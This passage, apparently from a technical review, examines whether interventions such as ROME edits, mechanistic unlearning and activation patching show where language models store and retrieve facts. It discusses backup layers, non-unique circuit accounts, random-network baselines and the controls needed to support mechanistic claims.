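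Splitting questions into steps also helps when the edits are stored outside the network. INLAY, an editor that keeps new facts in a separate table, answered 47.5 per cent of a sample of MQuAKE questions with splitting and 22.5 per cent without it.

### A wrong location or an incomplete change

An edit that doesn't spread to related questions hasn't reproduced all the effects of the original fact. It may have been made in the wrong place, or in the right place with a new value that lacks something the old one had. ROME optimizes its vector mainly to produce *Paris*, but the original vector may also have carried information about the country, its language and its currency.

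It isn't always clear how far an edit should spread. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider changing the winner of basketball's 1998 Most Valuable Player award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller, and ask whether Miller should then have played for Jordan's team. To avoid this ambiguity, they trained a small transformer on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in three rings, where each entity's position determines its neighbours. Moving one entity should therefore change its relations to others in a known way. Instead, ROME-style edits distorted the model's internal representation of the rings, and the distortion grew with the distance of the move. So an edit can also fail to spread because it damages representations that the model needs to draw inferences.

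Suppose that after an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model outputs "Paris" when asked for the city but still outputs "dollars" rather than "euros" when asked for the currency. The edit may have targeted the wrong site in the network, or it may have made an incomplete change. Two experiments on the unedited model would help to distinguish these explanations. One disrupts the proposed site, and the other copies in the model's own state for the Louvre, which carries whatever the model normally uses for a landmark in Paris.

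| Experiment | Right site, incomplete change | Wrong site |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the edited model about the currency | Dollars | Dollars |
| Disrupt the site in the unedited model | City and currency answers both suffer | Neither suffers much |
| Copy in the state for the Louvre | Answers become Paris and euros | Neither changes much |

Both explanations predict the same answer from the edited model, so benchmarks of edited models can't decide between them. If disrupting the site affects the model's answer about the city but not the one about the currency, the model gets the currency some other way, and the edit may have been in the right place for the fact it was meant to change. Single MLP layers have little effect on their own, so these experiments would have to disrupt a block of layers.

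The kind of wrong answer a model gives is weaker evidence. If the old answer survives, another route in the network may still be producing it. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models and found the old answer in only 20 to 27 per cent of them. In the rest, the model declined to answer or produced something unrelated, which suggests that the edit had often disturbed the related answer without correcting it. But putting the new fact in the prompt, which changes no weights, led to similar kinds of failure in GPT-2 XL, with the old answer in 32 per cent of cases.

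For questions with several steps, researchers can also vary where they make the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does this in GPT-J by adding copies of the edit in other layers, using 240 questions that need the edited fact in the first step and 359 that need it in the second. If a copy in a later layer led the model to answer the second group correctly, the new value would be adequate and the original edit would have been in too early a layer for those questions. Disrupting that later layer in the unedited model would then show whether the model normally looks up the fact there.

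## Removing facts at the layers that look them up

Researchers can also start by working out how a model recalls facts, without editing any weights, and then use that account to predict which edits will carry over to new questions and survive further training. If the predictions hold, the edits support the account.

### Looking up a subject and selecting one fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall by switching off parts of the computation. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly.

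They first looked for the layers in which information reaches the last token. Only attention can carry it there, so they blocked the last token from attending to the subject's tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

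Next, Geva and colleagues examined the vector at the subject's last token. They applied the model's output matrix to it, listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Iron Man, the list included *Marvel*, *Ultron* and *Stark*. The share of such tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. When they set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that token in GPT-2 XL, the share fell by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent. So the early MLP layers add many of the subject's properties, whichever one is needed to complete the prompt.

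The answer is then selected mostly by attention layers. In GPT-2 XL, the model's final answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's output at the last token for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention wasn't simply copying that vector's top word.

This agrees with much of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, and Geva and colleagues reached this result without optimising anything to produce a chosen answer. But they also found that some attention heads have a link from subject to answer in their own weights. They found such links for 30 per cent of the successful selections in GPT-2 XL and 39 per cent in GPT-J, which suggests that the MLP layers don't hold all the facts. The roles of MLP and attention layers may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive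 Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early MLP layers matter most for recall in GPT-type models, while recall in Qwen-type models depends more on attention.

### Several partial answers

The selection step is a sum of contributions from the model's components. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) measured how much each component adds directly to the scores of possible answers, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8B. They also split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

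For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read from *Colosseum* and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as *Italy* and *Rome*, whatever the question is. One such head still promotes *basketball* when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads read from *country* and raise the scores of countries in general, without favoring the correct one. A third type does both, and MLP layers at the last token also promote countries in general. *Italy* gets the highest score because all of these heads and layers promote it.

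Suppose the first type adds 2 points each to *Italy* and *Rome*, and the second adds 2 each to *Italy* and *Spain*. *Italy* then leads with 4. An edit to the late layers that takes 3 points from *Italy* would put *Rome* and *Spain* ahead, and the fact would appear to be gone. But the vector at *Colosseum* would still contain it, and a question in another form might retrieve it by a different route.

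The evidence comes from a small handwritten dataset, and Chughtai and colleagues counted a fact as known if the right answer was among the model's top ten words.

### Choosing layers by what they compute

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this account in *Mechanistic Unlearning* to predict how edits generalize across question formats. A model may use different late components to select an answer in different formats, but it should depend on the same earlier lookup in all of them. An edit to the lookup layers should therefore carry over to other formats, while an edit to the late components may work only for the format used in training.

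The researchers used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and their main dataset pairs each of 1,567 athletes with one sport (basketball, baseball or football). To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the model's internal states. The probes' accuracy rose steeply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so the researchers chose the MLPs in those layers.

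CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so they first found the components that directly affect the right answer's score, then the MLP layers that affect it through those components.

They compared these lookup layers with components chosen for their effect on the output, using causal tracing or a faster approximation called attribution patching. They also tried editing random components, all the MLP layers, and the whole model. In every case they changed the weights by ordinary training, with one loss term for the edit and others to preserve the remaining facts and performance on general text.

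### Removing basketball

In one task, Guo and colleagues trained models to stop giving the right sport for any basketball player. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct after this training. The third column is for multiple-choice questions about the same players. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Trained components | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
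|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Editing the components found by attribution patching worked perfectly on the original prompt, but the model still chose basketball for about three quarters of the players when given a list of options. Training random components removed almost nothing, so the multiple-choice score of 82.2 per cent after that training is probably close to an unedited model's. Compared with that score, the edits to the traced components hardly carried over to multiple-choice questions.

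Training the lookup layers worked best, but training every MLP layer or the whole model also gave much of the same advantage over training the layers chosen by tracing. With the lookup layers, the model scored 11 per cent on questions that offered four sports. A model that had only forgotten the facts would guess and score about 25 per cent, so this one had apparently learned, at least in part, to avoid answering *basketball*.

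Editing individual athletes is a better test, because a model can't pass it just by avoiding one word. Guo and colleagues edited models to assign 16 or 64 athletes one of the other two sports. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy on the new answer exceeded that of the other main methods by more than 40 per cent. When the researchers changed all the players of one sport to golf, it made little difference which components they edited.

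On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers again worked best on multiple-choice questions and caused slightly fewer unwanted changes to neighbouring facts. It also worked best on paraphrases, except when the experimenters edited 64 facts in four successive groups, where training random components worked better.

### What survives retraining

As with ROME, an edit that removes a fact and one that only cancels it can produce the same answers, but they may respond differently to further training. Suppose one neuron adds 3 points to the score for *basketball* when the model is asked about a certain player. Training can reduce that contribution to zero, or it can leave the contribution in place and make a later neuron subtract 3. The second edit is easier to undo. If the later neuron suppresses the answer for many players, retraining the model on some of them may weaken the suppression for all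 of them, so that the original contribution takes effect again.

Guo and colleagues tested for this by retraining edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and then asking about the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in guessing another's, so the models couldn't learn the missing answers from the retraining text. They recovered as much as 63 per cent of the removed information when the edits had targeted components found by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent when the edits had targeted the lookup layers.

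Recovery of this kind is good evidence that the information was still in the network. Failure to recover the information is weaker evidence that it is gone, because different retraining might have succeeded. If the figures are plain accuracies, 20 per cent is below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three sports, which would mean the edited models still leaned towards the false answers.

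The comparison with causal tracing overstates the case for the lookup layers. In their appendix, Guo and colleagues describe the whole model, all MLP layers, random MLP layers and random components as competitive with the lookup layers on this test. So the result shows that edits at output-traced components are fragile, but it is much weaker evidence that the lookup layers are special.

The other retraining tests did not distinguish between the methods. On CounterFact, recovery never exceeded 7 per cent, whichever components were edited. When the edit covered every player of one sport, all the models returned to full accuracy, because retraining on half of the basketball players teaches the model what to answer for the rest. Searching for a prompt that would bring the facts back recovered little except in Gemma-2-9B, where it recovered over 60 per cent after edits at output-traced components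 and under 40 per cent after edits to the lookup layers, all MLP layers or the whole model.

Guo and colleagues also ran probes on the edited models. After edits based on output tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, but it succeeded much less often after edits to the lookup layers. The location of the edits explains part of this difference. In Gemma-7B, both tracing methods favoured MLP layers after the lookup range, and a change there can't affect what a probe reads in earlier layers. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLP layers or random MLP layers disrupted the original information about as much as editing the lookup layers did.

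### Equal numbers of weights

A larger edit might last longer regardless of where it is made, so a fair comparison has to keep edit size constant. Guo and colleagues gave the lookup, traced and random selections the same number of trainable weights. The whole model and the full set of MLP layers had more trainable weights.

Edits to the same number of weights can still differ in how much they change those weights, because the researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for different selections. For 64 athletes, however, the rate used with causal tracing was at least as high as the rate for the lookup layers in all three models, so larger steps don't explain why the lookup edits did better there.

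They also repeated the comparison with masks that only delete weights, and varied how many they deleted. Deleting a small number of weights in the traced components was enough to remove basketball from answers to the original prompt, but only deletions in the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions. This is good evidence that the lookup layers' advantage doesn't come from a bigger edit. On CounterFact, deleting weights in the lookup layers again worked better on multiple-choice questions, but there were no significant differences on paraphrases or neighbouring facts.

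The masks give less support to Guo and colleagues' explanation that tracing leads training to the components that select an answer. When a mask could delete weights anywhere in the causally traced components, it removed 0.15 per cent of the model's answer-selecting MLP weights and 0.13 per cent of its lookup weights. The traced components also contained 36 per cent of the lookup weights, so the two sets overlapped considerably.

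### Early layers as a rule of thumb

The analysis of athletes identified nearly the same MLP layers in all three models, from about 2 to 8. MEMIT had already edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, so someone who had read that work could have picked the early MLP layers without training any probes.

Guo and colleagues don't report a comparison with that rule. Their random MLP layers could come from any depth, so the lookup layers may have done better because of the lookup mechanism or just because they are early. Testing a block of early layers chosen without analysis, and shifting it by a few layers in either direction, would help distinguish these explanations. If performance fell sharply outside the predicted range, the mechanism would explain the advantage. The CounterFact selection is harder to replace with a rule, since it came from measured connections between components.

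Even so, the results challenge a broad reading of *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which found that tracing didn't help to choose where to erase facts from GPT-J. Locating the stages of recall may be useful even if locating facts by their effect on the output isn't.

### Later tests of localised unlearning

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest null result. They tried to make Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They used three methods of locating the knowledge, each to choose 10 per cent of the neurons' output vectors for training. They then scored the results across the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, with higher scores being better. Random vectors scored higher than the best method in both models, with 0.529 against 0.525 in Llama and 0.582 against 0.542 in OLMo.

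Those methods might have chosen the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues also planted the facts in a known 10 per cent of the vectors. They then trained the model to forget the facts by changing either those vectors or an equal number of others. They found no significant difference between the two approaches across four training objectives and two models (every p-value was above 0.3). In one of the Llama tests, the score was 0.619 when they changed the vectors holding the facts and 0.625 when they changed the others.

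This result doesn't directly contradict Guo and colleagues. Lee and colleagues scattered both regions at random through all the layers, so their experiment can't show whether early layers are better than late ones for removing facts. Neurons in the same layer also add their outputs together, so one group can easily cancel what another contributes. Lee and colleagues' main experiments include no retraining, so they can't distinguish cancellation from removal.

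Boglioni and colleagues did retrain their models, and the models leaked the fewest email addresses when forgetting had been confined to the planted weights. Together, the two studies suggest that changing the right weights may matter little for immediate success and more for durability. But the method confined to the planted weights also used a different training objective from SimNPO, its closest competitor, so some of the difference may come from the objective. The 7-billion-parameter model also leaked no phone numbers with MemFlex, despite that method's poor precision. A cleaner test would use one objective throughout and vary only the weights.

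*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such results. It proposes that an edit's resistance to relearning depends more on which weights moved than on how far they moved. A durable edit changes the weights that matter for the unwanted facts and leaves alone those that matter for everything else.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) removes knowledge of particular people from models that handle images and text. Training the MLP layers with the strongest causal traces removed much of this knowledge while preserving the rest. Training middle-ranked layers removed too little, and training random or bottom-ranked layers of equal size removed it only as the model's other knowledge collapsed. This supports localisation, but it relies on the kind of output tracing that did badly in Guo and colleagues' tests. Attention also had a strong trace, yet training it removed almost nothing,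 so a strong trace alone was not a reliable guide to which parts to train.

*AI Engram* (2026) casts doubt on leaving attention out. In Llama-3.2-1B, editing three types of matrix worked as well on TOFU as editing all of them, and leaving those three out removed nearly all the effect. Two of the three set the attention weights, and the third is part of the MLP layer's expansion step. In image classifiers, *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) found almost no difference between masks of apparently important weights and random masks of equal size. The amount of a forgotten class that remained recoverable from the internal states differed by only 0.6 percentage points.

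There is more evidence for removing a fact before the model turns it into an answer than for targeting any fixed set of layers. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another on all but 5 per cent of it. The second copy predicted 61 per cent of the words in the answers it had never seen, since many of them follow from the words before. When they replaced its state at the last token with the first copy's whole state, it predicted all the words. A model that never learned a fact can therefore finish the computation once another model has formed the answer.

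The copying was almost certain to work at some layer, because little remains after the last one except the output matrix. The layer at which it began to work is more informative, and this varied widely from word to word. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate a separate boundary for each word and train the model to remove the answer there. They score forgetting from 0 to 1 by how hard it is to tell the model from one that never saw the data. With 5 per cent of TOFU to forget, their method scored 0.89 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the best method without a separate boundary for each word scored 0.54. With 10 per cent to forget in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, their method scored 0.16, and one of the methods without separate boundaries scored 0.37.

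Their boundary is at the last token, after attention has brought in information about the subject, and the training can change any layer before that boundary. The results therefore support intervening before the answer is complete, but not specifically in the MLP layers that look up the fact.

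## What the cases share: when an intervention supports a claim about mechanism

In each of the nine cases, researchers changed some part of a network and the output changed. That result could lead them to claim any of four things about the site:

1. It is sufficient, meaning that changing it alone can change the output.
2. It is necessary, meaning that the model stops giving its usual answer without it.
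3. It is the only such site, so the same kind of change would fail anywhere else.
4. The unedited model uses it to produce the answer on ordinary input.

Only the fourth claim is about the original mechanism, and a successful edit directly supports only the first.

### A lamp with two switches

Suppose a lamp has two switches, A and B, and lights if either is on. One evening A is on, B is off and the lamp is lit. To test B, someone turns A off, so the lamp goes out, and then turns B on. The lamp lights, so B is sufficient. But B wasn't necessary that evening, it isn't the only switch that works, and before the test all the current was flowing through A.

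Suppose either of two switches can light a lamp. When both are on, turning one off changes nothing, so a test of necessity would suggest that neither switch matters. If the lamp instead needs both switches, turning off either one makes the room dark, but turning on just one does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda call these arrangements OR and AND gates. In a network, restoring one state at a time identifies both parts of an OR gate and neither part of an AND gate, and disrupting one at a time does the reverse.

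They also show that a site can be sufficient just because it comes late in the computation. In their toy example, an attention head copies *Nobel* to the token *Peace*, and a neuron responds to the combination by promoting *Prize*. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back *Prize*, even though the model also needs the head, because the restored output already reflects the head's contribution.

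The table compares the nine cases. Some of the entries are matters of judgement, particularly in the last column.

| Site | Sufficient to change the output | Necessary for the usual answer | The only such site | Used by the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP matrix edited with ROME, GPT-2 XL | Yes | Usually not | No | Not shown |
| Knowledge neurons, BERT | Sometimes | Partly | Not settled | Some evidence |
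| Traced MLP layers, GPT-J | Yes | Not settled | No | Some evidence |
| Heads selected for truthfulness, Alpaca-7B | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Learned direction in an MLP layer, GPT-2 Small | Rarely | No | No | Probably not |
| Texas features, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Partly | No | Good evidence |
| Masked weights in an edited matrix | Usually | Partly | No | Unclear |
| MLP layers edited before the negation tests | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
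| Lookup MLP layers, Gemma and Llama | Yes | Partly | No | Some evidence |

In seven of the nine cases, changes at other sites also worked. Any evidence that the unedited model uses a site comes mostly from methods other than a successful edit, such as causal tracing, switching neurons off or copying in features from another prompt.

Few researchers have tested several of these claims on the same knowledge. A survey from August 2026 sorts 96 papers by whether they provide evidence of three kinds of localisation: readable, causal and editable. These roughly match the three meanings of "located here". Of the 79 papers with evidence of at least one kind, 24 covered two and none covered all three. Sixteen of the 24 combined readability with interventions, five interventions with weight edits, and three readability with weight edits.

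Even a paper that covers two kinds of evidence may not compare the locations it finds with each. Most direct comparisons are between causal effects and editing, as in the GPT-J experiments. The survey's conclusion is only that one kind of evidence can't substitute for another, so the three may still be related.

### Later layers that compensate

Disabling a site to see whether the answer gets worse can be a misleading test of whether a model uses that site. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed why in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. For each attention and MLP layer, they first measured how much its output directly added to the score of the model's top word. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

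For most prompts and layers, disabling a layer lowered the top word's score by less than the layer's direct contribution. The fall should have been at least that large, since disabling a layer may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. When one attention layer was disabled, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. If a layer there adds 10 points to the score, removing it might lower the final score by only 3.

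In the first response, another component takes over when a layer is removed. In the second, a component that normally lowers the score lowers it less because there is less to counteract. Either can make a layer look less important than it is, and McGrath and colleagues warn that networks are more likely to compensate in this way for the more important components. The compensation is usually incomplete, so a clear drop in the score is still evidence that a layer matters, but the absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

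In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect in several model families and sizes when they removed single attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was again incomplete, and its strength varied. Backups also seem to exist at the subject's tokens, where models look up facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* reports alternative sets of layers there, whereas earlier work on backups had mainly examined the last token.

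Layers also counteract one another without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer added, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, which for two vectors of equal length means that the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it.

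The vector an edit writes might therefore also be weaker when it reaches later layers. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so experiments on GPT-2 XL may be a poor guide to newer models in this respect.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) relates the problem of backups to what philosophers call overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. It also points out that even if B depends on A and C depends on B, C may not depend on A. Testing the links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin separately would therefore not have shown that Austin depended on Dallas. The researchers studying Haiku avoided this problem by also checking how suppressing the Dallas features changed the final answer.

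### Many accounts of the same network

Even when an account passes every test, other accounts may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted these alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

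They first tested every possible sub-network to see which could do the task alone, and found 85 that gave all the right answers. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that was consistent with its activations. The sub-networks had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite order, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR. They searched for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps and tested them by swapping activations between inputs, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways in total, so the tests couldn't determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

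The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

These counts are probably high partly because the task is simple. XOR has only four input combinations, too few to rule out many wrong accounts. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, at least up to four gates, and a language model has far more to do. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working sub-networks.

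Sometimes another intervention can settle the matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a small system equivalent to the lamp, in which one signal turns both switches on or off together. Suppose a researcher tests an account by removing every switch it leaves out and checking whether the lamp still follows the signal. The accounts "only A", "only B" and "both" all pass. Choosing the simplest one doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple.

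If the researcher instead turns on A while the signal is off, the lamp lights, which rules out "only B". Turning on B alone also lights the lamp, which rules out "only A" and leaves "both". In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible routes.

Researchers can also choose how to map an algorithm onto a network. DAS looks for directions, so it can find only linear mappings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows arbitrarily complicated mappings. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm with the same outputs, some such mapping matches them perfectly. Roughly, if every input produces a different internal state, a flexible enough mapping can recognise the input and assign whatever intermediate value the algorithm calls for. When an intervention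 changes that value, the mapping can convert the new value into an internal state that produces the required output, so the mapping in effect carries out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this on Pythia language models with random weights, using sentences like "John gave something to Mary". These models can't do the task, but the interventions still matched the algorithm's predictions 100 per cent of the time. As the models were trained, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the mapping may therefore be better evidence of what a network has learned than the match rate.

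The proof does not apply if only linear mappings are allowed, but the results then depend on the assumption that networks represent the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this assumption, reporting that no case was known of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But most researchers have searched with linear methods, so they may have missed such cases.

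### Random networks and a familiar chip

The dead salmon was part of a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and recommends repeating each analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If *B* is the number of random copies, then

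*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random copies, all scoring lower than the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Layers with random weights preserve much of the information in the words themselves, so a probe can beat chance even if the network has computed nothing relevant.

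These tests cover only probes, but interventions can also succeed in random networks. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings did so, and so did the direction that Makelov and colleagues found with random MLP weights.

Disabling a part can be misleading even when the effect is real. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early processor whose design is fully understood. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others.

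Transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game may or may not need. A researcher who didn't know the design might still conclude that some of these were Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games. The same caution applies to a neuron that a language model needs for one fact and not for a few others. Jonas and Kording also suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, which is a reason to choose prompts that differ in only one respect.

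### The case for relying on interventions

Despite these problems, interventions are still the best available evidence about mechanism. Unlike probes, they show whether changing a state affects the output. Researchers can also intervene on networks far more freely than on brains. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers know every parameter of a network, can read every internal value and can quickly run long series of interventions. When several accounts fit the results, researchers usually intervene in more ways to decide between them, as in the lamp example.

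Some researchers also question whether an account has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an account is good enough if it lets people predict and control what a network does. They compare rival accounts to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

Rival accounts of a network sometimes make different predictions. "Only A" and "only B" make the same predictions about the lamp until someone operates one switch by itself. That difference matters to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous fact, because disabling A leaves B working.

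### Controls that would strengthen an edit

The most basic control is to make the same kind of edit elsewhere in the network, with the same optimisation effort and number of adjustable weights, as Wang and Veitch did with random heads in Alpaca-7B. It also helps to apply the method to a target that should give a different result, as Niu and colleagues did when they used the search for knowledge neurons on grammar instead of facts.

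Researchers should also disrupt the proposed site in the unedited model, which nobody did for the truthful heads. Because other sites might take over, they should disable the site both alone and together with those backups. Replacing its state with one from another prompt is safer than strongly reversing it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Texas features in Haiku.

If an optimiser chose the change, a useful comparison is to copy the whole state from another prompt into the same site. This comparison cast doubt on the learned direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP layer.

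Some trials should also copy in the state from a statement of a different fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a version of Pythia-410M that had learned facts about countries as statements but couldn't produce them in a list format. Copying in the state from the end of the matching statement, at any of layers 1 to 5, raised its accuracy from zero to about 95 per cent, but a state from a statement of a different fact raised it to between 93 and 96 per cent. The copied state must mainly have supplied something that the statements had in common, perhaps a signal to retrieve the answer, while the fact itself came from elsewhere in the model. Without the second test, the first result would have looked like strong evidence that the state contained the fact.

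Where possible, researchers should try the method on a model in which they planted the information themselves, as Boglioni and colleagues did with email addresses.

Finally, an edit should lead to correct answers that nobody optimised it to produce. The feature swaps in Haiku passed this test because each new place led to its own capital. A failure is informative only if the unedited model can do the same kind of task. The negation tests therefore require first checking how often the unedited model says that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue "is not" French.
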